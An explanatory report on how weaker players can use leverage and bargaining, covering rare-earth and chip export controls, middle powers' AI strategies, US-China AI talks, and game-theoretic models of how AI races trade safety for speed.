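A weaker player's leverage won't last as long if the player uses it. Suppose losing a component would cost a large manufacturer $20 million a year for the five years it would take to find another source, or $100 million in all, while keeping a second source ready would cost $10 million. If the manufacturer thinks there is a 5% chance of being cut off, its expected loss is $5 million, so it doesn't pay for a second source. If the supplier then makes a threat and the manufacturer raises its estimate to 30%, the expected loss is $30 million and a second source is worth paying for. The supplier may win a concession once, but its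 next threat will be much weaker.

#### China's rare earths

Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets for electric motors, weapons and many other products. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory for a week because it had run short of magnets.

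In June the two governments agreed that China would approve more exports, and the United States soon lifted new restrictions on selling chip-design software to China. On October 9, China announced much broader controls, which would have applied even to some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. After he and President Xi met on October 30, China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States reduced a tariff and suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China also applied other pressure, such as buying fewer American soybeans, but the shortage of magnets almost certainly helped it win these concessions.

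It also made the United States spend more on substitutes. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American mining company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. After China restricted rare-earth supplies to Japan in 2010, Japan similarly invested in an Australian producer and, over roughly a decade, cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. A player that controls something hard to produce can evidently use that leverage without losing all of it.

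#### Dutch chip-making machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship one to China. In September 2023 it also began requiring licences to export some of ASML's less advanced machines, and extended the requirement a year later.

These restrictions have slowed China's chip industry. Chinese companies have made fairly advanced chips with older machines, but at higher cost. They also bought machines while they could, and China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. It had not yet produced working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

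The Netherlands has mostly used this position to support American policy, under American pressure. ASML's machines contain important American parts, including a light source made in San Diego, so the United States could restrict sales itself. A weaker player should check whether it controls who gets a supply before counting on that supply for leverage.

The weaker player should also check what the other side could withhold in return. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, and carmakers in several countries ran short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

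### Countries without frontier AI developers

Most countries have no company that can build the most advanced AI models. The wealthier of these countries, often called middle powers, worry about depending on the United States or China. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among those trying to build "sovereign AI" as an alternative.

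Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that American allies can lose access to frontier AI as a side effect of domestic policy, without anyone in Washington seriously considering them. Leverage is of little use against a government that hasn't noticed it, so a middle power would need to explain beforehand what its cooperation is worth.

#### Building models together

No middle power is likely to catch up alone. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. The Bennett School (2026) calls total self-reliance in AI an illusion. These points count strongly against each country building everything itself, but less against a joint project with a narrower aim.

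The most ambitious proposal, in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, is for a group of allies to build a frontier model as a fallback if they can't secure access to American ones. It would cost about $500 billion over four years. Leicht expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so two years of negotiation would nearly double it.

The Paris Peace Forum's *A blueprint for multinational advanced AI development* is more optimistic. It proposes that "AI bridge powers" pool computing power, researchers and data, and counts more than €20 billion of European computing projects towards the pool. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Those 87 include people who have already moved to American companies, which makes the figure less reassuring. The large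 gap between the two budgets partly reflects different aims. Leicht wants a model at the frontier, whereas the Paris Peace Forum points to DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that good design can get close to the frontier for much less money.

*Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) compares such a project to Airbus, which European governments created in the 1970s to compete with Boeing. Airbus took about three decades to overtake Boeing in annual deliveries. A project that slow could work in AI if the prize is a lasting market, but not if the race to superintelligence ends within a few years.

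So far, middle powers have cooperated on a much smaller scale. Taylor and Tan report that AI laboratories and cloud providers pooled computing power for Apertus, an open-source model built in Switzerland. In the Taipei Times version of their article (2025), they also call for expanding a nonprofit service that lets people use such models online. In April 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere made a deal with Germany's Aleph Alpha.

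Countries that paid nothing can also use an open model, so some may free-ride. Members could reserve other benefits for those who pay, such as computing time or a say in what the next model is for.

#### Using other countries' models

Some researchers think middle powers should instead compete on how well they use AI. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models close to the frontier are good enough for most purposes, from manufacturing to healthcare. Brookings recommends that a joint effort focus on critical and regulated uses, where control and reliability matter more than cost. This is probably the best use of a small budget, but it leaves open where the models will come from.

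Competition between the United States and China helps weaker countries. Suppose access to the best American model is worth 10 to a country, and a free Chinese open-weight model is worth 7. The country should then pay no more than 3 for the American model, but might have to pay almost 10 if it had no alternative. If both suppliers later cut it off, it can also keep using a Chinese model it has already downloaded. Like Alice in the truel, however, it would be in trouble if the two stronger players agreed to keep their best models to themselves.

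#### Withholding what the leader needs

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, describes four approaches: specialising in part of the AI supply chain, aligning with the US or China, sharing resources with other countries, and using suppliers from several countries. According to the paper, a country that specialises should invest in only one or two areas and be able to block foreign takeovers of important companies. It could then offer its speciality in exchange for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing power.

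Leicht similarly thinks that middle powers could gain leverage from industrial capacity that American AI companies will need, and warns them not to give it up for little in return. They would also have to modernise their factories, or the United States would rebuild the capacity at home. The rare-earth case suggests rebuilding can take many years. But AI may shorten this by speeding up engineering, so a middle power should try to turn its leverage into a long-term contract early.

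Chatham House thinks that for many middle powers the most coherent strategy is to align with the United States or China. This makes sense for a country that has nothing scarce to supply and can trust the leader it aligns with. A country with a scarce supplier like ASML can ask for more, and would be unwise to give up its other options before it has a firm promise of access.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that middle powers form a coalition to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. The coalition would use trade restrictions to push other countries into a system for verifying that nobody was building it. The coalition wouldn't need to catch up with the leaders, and the supplies it withheld would have to stay scarce only until the leaders joined.

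Such a coalition would be very hard to hold together. Every country would benefit from avoiding a disaster whether or not it had joined, so each would be tempted to let the others bear the cost of lost trade. The United States could also offer one essential supplier military protection and access to its best models in return for leaving. The coalition would have a better chance if it started with the few countries whose supplies are hardest to replace, and if the others agreed in advance to compensate them for lost sales.

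## Negotiating a share instead of competing

A weaker player can use threats, allies or scarce supplies to get better terms, but it may have something to bargain with even without them. Competing uses up both sides' resources, so both can gain by dividing the prize and keeping what they would have used.

Suppose a prize is worth 1, the weaker side has a 20% chance of winning a fight for it, and fighting costs each side 0.1. The weaker side can expect 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from fighting, so it gains from any larger share. The stronger side can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so it gains as long as it gives away less than 0.3. Both therefore prefer any share for the weaker side between 0.1 and 0.3 to a fight. In general, the limits are

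p − w and p + s

where p is the weaker side's chance of winning, and w and s are the costs of fighting to the weaker and stronger sides. Political scientists call the space between them the bargaining range. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, which makes it a puzzle that rational states ever fight.

The range of shares that both sides would accept is wider when they would waste more by competing. In the 4-to-1 lottery contest, each side spends 16% of what the prize is worth to it, so the weaker side's negotiated share could be anything from 4% to 36%. In the all-pay auction, the range is 0% to 25%.

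### What moves the limits

If the stronger side's losses from fighting would be 0.2 instead of 0.1, the upper limit rises to 0.4. If the weaker side's losses from fighting would be more than 0.2, it expects to do better with no share than by fighting, so the stronger side can offer it nothing. A weaker player should therefore try to reduce its own losses from fighting before it negotiates, even if it never means to fight.

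An outside option, which is what a side could get by walking away, can also change the least that side will accept. If the weaker side could sell its claim to someone else for 0.15, it would refuse anything less. If the buyer offered only 0.05, the weaker side's minimum would stay at 0.1, because fighting is already worth that much to it.

Patience affects where in the range the two sides settle. In a 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns making offers, and each loses by waiting. Suppose the contest continues while they negotiate, so that each month of talks delays the 0.2 they would save by settling. If a gain next month is worth 95% of the same gain today to the stronger side, but only 90% to the weaker one, the stronger side gets about two-thirds of the saving. The weaker side gets a share of about 0.165, compared with about 0.2 if both were equally patient.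 A company that will run out of cash in the spring should start negotiating well before then.

### Why settlements fail

The two sides may disagree about the weaker side's chance of winning. With costs of 0.1 each, no deal is possible if the weaker side's estimate is more than 20 percentage points higher than the stronger side's. For example, a weaker side that puts its chance at 40% wants at least 0.3, and a stronger side that puts that chance at 15% won't give up more than 0.25.

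They could in principle settle this by comparing evidence, but Fearon points out that each has a reason to mislead the other. Suppose both know the odds, but the stronger side doesn't know whether fighting would cost the weaker side 0.1 or only 0.02. If the cost is 0.02, the weaker side would refuse any share below 0.18. If the stronger side can make one final offer, it has two sensible choices.

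- It can offer 0.18, which the weaker side would accept in either case, and keep 0.82.
- It can offer 0.1. It then keeps 0.9 if the weaker side's cost is high, but has to fight, for an expected 0.7, if the cost is low.

The lower offer is better for the stronger side if it thinks the weaker side is more than 60% likely to have high fighting costs. Asking wouldn't help, because a weaker side with high costs would also say they were low. A weaker player whose costs really are low should look for evidence that a bluffer couldn't produce, such as audited accounts. But some evidence is too valuable to show. For example, a state that reveals its best defences may no longer be able to use them.

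Two sides can still negotiate over a prize that nobody can divide, and Fearon doesn't count indivisibility among the two main reasons for war. One side can pay the other for the prize, or they can draw lots. If the weaker side would have a 20% chance of winning a fight, a draw can give it the same chance without the damage of fighting. But the loser of the draw might fight anyway, especially if it is the stronger side.

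That is an example of the commitment problem, Fearon's other main explanation for failed bargaining. A deal fails if one side will later have both the power and a reason to break it. This problem matters most to a player that expects to fall further behind.

Suppose two companies want a market that will be worth $10 million this year and $90 million next year. A price war now would cost each of them $5 million, and the winner would have the market in both years. The smaller company has a 20% chance of winning, so it can expect 0.2 × 100 − 5 = $15 million from the price war. The larger one can expect $75 million. Both would do better if the smaller company got $10 million this year and another $10 million next year.

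By next year, however, the smaller company's chance of winning a price war will have fallen to 5%. Fighting would then bring in $4.5 million on average and cost $5 million, so the smaller company would give in, and the larger company would have no reason to pay what it promised. The smaller company can therefore count only on this year's $10 million. That is less than $15 million, so it starts the price war now.

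If the smaller company's chance of winning were to fall only to 15%, it could expect to gain $8.5 million by fighting next year, so the larger company would have to leave it at least that much. Together with this year's $10 million, that is enough to keep the peace. The peace would hold as long as the smaller company's chance stayed above about 11%. A player can therefore wait while it gets somewhat weaker, as long as its opponent will still have reason to buy it off.

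| Remedy | How it would work for the two companies | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | The larger company borrows against next year's profits and pays $20 million now | The smaller one could take the money and fight anyway, unless it gives up the means to fight at the same moment |
| Outside enforcement | A court makes the larger company pay the second $10 million | The smaller company has to think enforcement is at least 50% likely |
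| Shared control | A joint company runs the business, and the smaller partner owns 20% and can veto changes to the agreement | The larger partner could build a competing business outside the joint company |
| Gradual exchange | The smaller company licenses patents month by month, and the larger one pays month by month | It stops working once the larger company no longer needs the patents |

Payment in advance is usually best for a player in decline, because it doesn't depend on how the other side behaves later. Gradual exchange suits players whose positions are more stable. States have much less access to outside enforcement than companies do.

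### Refusing unfair terms

When two sides deal with each other repeatedly, the weaker one may be able to refuse bad terms now to get better ones later. The standard model is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5.

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can extort the other in this game. The extortioner varies how often it cooperates according to what happened in the last round. It can thereby ensure that its gain over what it would get if both players always refused is, say, three times the other player's gain. If the extortioner never changes its strategy, the other player does best by always cooperating. The extortioner then averages 3.73 per round and the other player 1.91.

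*What game theory can teach us about standing up to bullies* (Kelly, 2023) describes "unbending" strategies against an extortioner, which the mathematicians Xingru Chen and Feng Fu reported that year. An unbending player holds back some cooperation, which reduces their own payoff but reduces the extortioner's more. The extortioner's best response is to offer a fair split.

The table shows this for a strategy that always cooperates after the other player cooperates but only occasionally after a refusal. In each pair of numbers, the extortioner's average payoff comes first.

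| How much more the extortioner demands | Other player always cooperates | Other player is unbending |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Twice the other's gain | 3.5, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| Three times the other's gain | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.2, 1.4 |

Demanding more earns the extortioner more against someone who always cooperates, but less against the unbending player. In the last row, the unbending player loses about 0.5 per round by holding out and gains about 1.1 per round once the extortioner becomes fair. If the extortioner takes 20 rounds to become fair, the unbending player needs about ten fair rounds afterwards to come out ahead.

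So refusing is worthwhile only if the relationship will last and the other side will adjust. A stronger player may never adjust if it can easily replace its partner or keeps to a fixed policy with everyone. The two players in this game can also hurt each other equally, while a weaker player often can't do as much harm as a stronger one. Fu gives the example of a strike, which can shift the balance of power towards farmworkers facing a large corporation. One worker refusing alone would have little effect. Christian Hilbe, a mathematician who was not involved in the study, notes that people often do resist extortion and that this hurts both parties. Refusing is especially risky for a player that is falling behind, because nobody may need its cooperation in the later rounds, when it hopes to recover its losses.

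### What AI leaders and laggards could trade

A leader in AI could offer a laggard access to its technology, a share of the benefits, or a promise not to use its advantage against the laggard. The laggard could offer to stop or slow its research, supply things the leader needs, or share warnings about accidents.

| Offer | Can the other side check it? | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|
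| Use of the leader's models over the internet | Mostly, by using them | Yes, immediately |
| A copy of a model | Yes | No |
| A share of future profits | Only by auditing the leader | Yes, unless someone can enforce the deal |
| A promise not to attack or coerce | Not until it matters | Yes |
| A halt to the laggard's research | Only with intrusive inspections | Yes |
| Scarce supplies | Yes | Yes, for future deliveries |
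| Reports of accidents | Partly | Yes, by staying silent |

A laggard that doubts the leader's promises should prefer a copy of a model to a promise of later benefits, because it gets the copy immediately. The leader would rather make the promise, partly because it can't control what the laggard does with a copy. Sharing the wealth from superintelligence is the easiest thing for the leader to promise, but that promise is also the least reliable, because the leader may be too powerful for anyone to enforce it by the time the wealth exists.

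The severity of this problem depends on how much power the winner would have. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks, would give its owner only limited leverage over a nuclear-armed state. He doubts that AI could neutralise a well-protected nuclear arsenal. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion.

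If that is right, a nuclear-armed laggard resembles the small company whose chance falls to 15% instead of 5%. It can safely let the leader win and bargain afterwards. A country without nuclear weapons has more reason to insist on getting something first. But political leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller argues in the same collection, and a government that expects to become helpless may refuse a deal that would have been safe. Mueller suggests that transparency or shared technology could make waiting more attractive than attacking. He also notes that China might be happy to let American companies reach AGI first and then copy them. China would then have a good outside option, so an offer of access would have to be better than what it could get by copying.

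Verification is a problem for both sides. In another chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear programmes have distinctive facilities, but military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example with watermarks or special hardware. Companies might join to keep access to profitable markets.

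This could help with promises about weapons. It would help less with a promise to stop building more capable AI, because a system that nobody designed for military use could still decide the race. Detecting a secretly resumed project would also be difficult. Fearon sees a better basis for agreement in the shared interest in keeping AI-designed biological and chemical weapons away from individuals and small groups. He expects monitoring to be hard there too, but neither state would weaken itself much against the other by keeping such a promise.

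### How far governments have got

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have so far exchanged few concessions. President Trump and President Xi discussed guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). After they met again in Washington in September, both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would tell the other.

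Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but they didn't go into how to define it. He also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

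US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the most specific result, an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this would work. It would also be very hard for outsiders to check whether a person had really made the decision.

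An incident channel is easier to maintain, because it requires little of either side and both benefit from avoiding a misunderstanding. But none of this gives the laggard a reason to stop racing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

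In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham proposes a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. It has four parts: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain is seeking this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

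Agreement will be difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek article based on reporting by Politico, describes a plan that has to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies on a very tight schedule. The four principles don't promise lagging countries access to advanced models or a share of the profits. Britain has offered other governments the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. That help and the independent checks may be the most useful parts of the plan for a country without its own AI developers, since they would make it easier to tell whether the leaders were keeping any other promises.

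## How an AI race rewards risk, and what being behind does to safety

An agreement to stop racing is much easier to keep if each side would rather stop once the other has. That is rarely true in a patent race, because a company whose rival stops can take the whole prize. An AI race may be different, because haste can cause a disaster, such as loss of control over an AI system, that ruins every side no matter who caused it.

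Rendall and colleagues point out that building AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety. They expect a race to leave less time to work out how to make very capable AI do what people want, and to draw money and researchers away from that problem. A race would also make the United States and China less willing to work together on it. Secrecy would probably increase too, making the risks harder to debate in public.

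### Is it a Prisoner's Dilemma or a stag hunt?

People who favour racing often describe the situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The main alternative model is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag if the other will help, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone catches nothing.

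Suppose two equal sides can either race to build superintelligence or pause, and each gets 0 if both pause. Let W be the gain from winning, D the size of a disaster, and p the chance that whoever builds superintelligence causes one. A side that races against a paused rival is sure to get there first, so it can expect

(1 − p)W − pD

This is worse than pausing if

p > W / (W + D)

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the dividing line is a 10% chance of disaster. If it is 99 times as bad, the line is 1%. The table shows one side's expected payoffs above and below the line when winning is worth 10, losing −10 and a disaster −90.

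| Chance of disaster | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | +5 | −14 | −4.5 |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 |

At 5%, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had paused. At 20%, it is a stag hunt, in which each side would rather pause if the other has paused, but would still race if it expected the other to.

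How bad it would be to lose affects how much trust each side needs, but not where the dividing line falls, because a side can't lose to a rival that has paused. At a 20% chance of disaster, a side should pause if it thinks the rival is more than 44% likely to pause too. If losing were worth −40 instead of −10, that figure would rise to 67%. A side also needs more trust when the risk is close to the dividing line. With the original payoffs and a 12% chance of disaster, it would have to be about 81% sure that its rival would pause.

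A weaker player needs less trust in its rival to justify pausing than a stronger one does, because it would probably have lost anyway and so gives up less if the rival doesn't pause. If the weaker player would win only one race in five and the chance of disaster is 20%, it should pause when it thinks the rival is more than 24% likely to pause too. The stronger player would have to be more than 56% sure.

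A government may also lose something by pausing. If it expects advanced AI to cure diseases and counts the loss from waiting as 5, the threshold in this example rises from 10% to 15%.

The two sides may also disagree about the danger. If one thinks the chance of disaster is 5% and the other thinks it is 20%, the first will race regardless, and the second will then race too. Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, but others are much less worried. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

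Other models have a similar dividing line. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies can keep racing forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high.

#### When neither side can stop

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, draw the line in a different place. In their model, written for RAND, one of two countries is certain to build AGI. Each chooses only between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. Getting AGI first is worth A, and getting it second is worth B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other speeds up has a chance x of being first, where x is less than one half. If either speeds up, both suffer an expected loss of c. The race is a Prisoner's Dilemma if

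(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The winner's advantage, A − B, is how much better it is for a country to win the race safely than to see its rival win it safely. Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 25%. If only one country speeds up, its chance of being first rises from 50% to 75%, which is worth a quarter of 60, or 15. If the expected loss from haste is 10, both countries speed up. If it is 20, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it, so the race becomes a stag hunt, despite the paper's title.

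A credible promise to share the benefits of AGI could have the same effect. If it raised B from 40 to 70, speeding up would be worth only 7.5, and an expected loss of 10 would be enough to make restraint stable.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which research brings some benefit before AGI arrives. In such a race, restraint is easier to sustain while AGI still seems far away. Suppose a country that has sped up alone expects to be 5 units better off when AGI arrives than if it had kept to the normal pace. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as the normal pace yields about 0.6 units more per round than speeding up alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield 5 units more.

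The model assumes the two countries are equal and see the danger the same way, and Abraham and colleagues list both assumptions among its limits. A country that is behind may have less reason to speed up. If speeding up raised its chance of being first only from 10% to 20%, it would gain 6 in this example, less than the expected loss of 10, so it would keep to the normal pace if the leader did.

#### A dilemma of trust

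In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They argue that the assumptions that make racing look attractive also make it very dangerous. For instance, if superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, a rival might go to war to prevent its development, and losing control of it would be catastrophic.

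This is a good reason to doubt anyone who describes the prize as enormous and the danger as small. But it doesn't prove the danger is above the line. A system could be very powerful and still easy to control, and a government that believed this would see the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The two games call for different agreements. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by cheating, so an agreement needs penalties, whereas in a stag hunt each side mainly needs to know that the other has paused. Abraham and colleagues think that even when the incentives favour restraint, the United States and China would need ways to share information and verify each other's commitments. Verification may be hard to arrange, but it is a smaller commitment for the two governments than giving someone the power to punish them.

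Both calculations assume that a second racer adds no danger once the first has started, which is why neither side would stop alone. If each racer adds some danger, a side may do better to stop even if the other carries on.

### Who cuts more corners?

A side that races can still choose how carefully to do it. Most work on this choice starts from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is its chance of avoiding a disaster. For each team, its own safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0. Armstrong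 and colleagues use the term "enmity" for e, which is how much more a team values its own safe win than a rival's.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by g. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win by choosing slightly less than s − g. Winning that way is worth about s − g to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard will therefore accept defeat only if

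s ≤ g / e

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader doesn't need to take any risk.

In this model, the laggard is always less careful than the leader, but its carelessness does no direct harm because it never wins. It makes the race dangerous by being close enough that the leader must cut corners to stay ahead.

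#### Adding luck

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race that the player with the lower score can sometimes win. The chance of winning depends on the difference between the two scores and on how decisive the race is, which they call m. Luck matters less as m rises, and the 2016 model is the extreme case with no luck.

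Take two states that know each other's capability and think losing would be as bad as a disaster, so that e is 1. In equilibrium, each chooses a safety level of

1 ÷ (m × the rival's chance of winning)

or 1 if this comes to more than 1. A state can afford to be careful when its rival is unlikely to win. The table gives the results when m is 4, and the last column compares them with a race in which the higher score always wins.

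| Lead in capability | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster if the higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.31 | 60% | 0.63 | 0.42 | 46% | 69% |
| 0.69 | 70% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 31% | 31% |
| 0.94 | 75% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 17% | 6% |

The laggard becomes less careful as it falls further behind, because it needs speed more. In the last row it wins a quarter of the time and causes every disaster. But the race as a whole becomes safer as the gap widens, because the laggard wins less often and the leader can give up more of its lead for safety.

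Emery-Xu and colleagues find that decisive races are usually more dangerous, as the first two rows show. When the two sides are close and luck plays no part, even a small cut in safety is enough to win. When the gap is wide, a less decisive race can be more dangerous, as in the last row, because luck gives a laggard that cuts safety some chance of winning.

Learning about a rival's capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. Two states will compete less if they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but they will cut safety drastically if they discover that their capabilities are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, on average, a race is safer when both sides' capabilities are public than when each side knows only its own, unless the race is very decisive.

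Their historical example is the Manhattan Project. The United States kept working on the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got, even though the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. A player that is far behind may therefore want the leader to know it, although a weaker player usually gains by hiding its weakness.

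The race also becomes more dangerous if the total risk depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. Each side then has less influence over that risk and can leave it to the other to be careful, much as allies leave it to each other to pay for a war.

#### When the laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a gap between rivals can be more dangerous than a close race. In its model, states learn to use a technology more safely over time, and each can either use a risky version now or wait until it has learned more.

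A simplified example shows when a laggard would rather gamble. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits. If it uses a risky system now, it will win with probability w and cause a disaster with probability d. On the same scale as before, where losing is e worse than winning and a disaster is 1 worse, waiting costs the laggard e. Gambling costs it d + (1 − w − d)e on average, which is less if

e > d / (w + d)

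With a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster, the laggard gambles if e is more than 0.25. If it is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 2%, it gambles only if e is more than 0.83. The most dangerous laggard is therefore a hostile one that is not too far behind, as Stafford and colleagues also find. If that laggard catches up and learns to get the same 30% chance of winning with only a 1% chance of disaster, the world becomes safer.

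Making the technology safer can increase the risk of disaster, an effect Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. Suppose e is 0.4, the chance of winning is 30% and the chance of disaster is 25%. The laggard waits, because it would gamble only if e were above 0.45. If a safety improvement then cuts the chance of disaster to 15%, the threshold falls to 0.33 and the laggard gambles, adding a 15% risk that wasn't there before. A further cut to 5% would lower that risk but not remove it.

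In all three models, hostility makes a race more dangerous. The models differ on whether the race becomes safer when a laggard catches up. In the first two, catching up only makes the competition closer, so the leader takes more risks and the race as a whole becomes more dangerous. In the third, the laggard also learns how to be safe as it catches up, and gains a reason to be patient.

Either could be true of AI. A developer that catches up by copying a rival's AI system may gain capability without learning much about how to control it, which is closer to the first two models. One that catches up through its own research probably learns more about both capability and control. A leader facing a hostile laggard might try to share its safety methods without the rest of its technology, but it should first consider whether those methods would make the laggard willing to use something it now considers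 too dangerous.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports a 2026 result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing a fixed amount of resources among more companies shifts resources from safety towards speed. A small company that enters the race intending to be the careful one should consider that its entry could shift its competitors in this way.

### What people do in a risky race

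Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas online in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people who each played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the points.

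The winner, but not the loser, then risked losing everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, if the maximum was 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The table compares what a player could expect to earn from simple strategies with what people did from the second round on.

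| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Both always Unsafe | How often people chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 56.4% |

When the maximum risk is 10%, racing is the better choice whatever the other player does. When it is 60% or 90%, a player who could only choose Unsafe every round or never would want to match the other player, as in a stag hunt. But players could also choose Unsafe just once, which was enough to beat someone who never did. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that single choice would carry a 10% risk and raise the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

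People's behaviour changed much less than the payoffs did. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe more often at 10%, a level added after the first results, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

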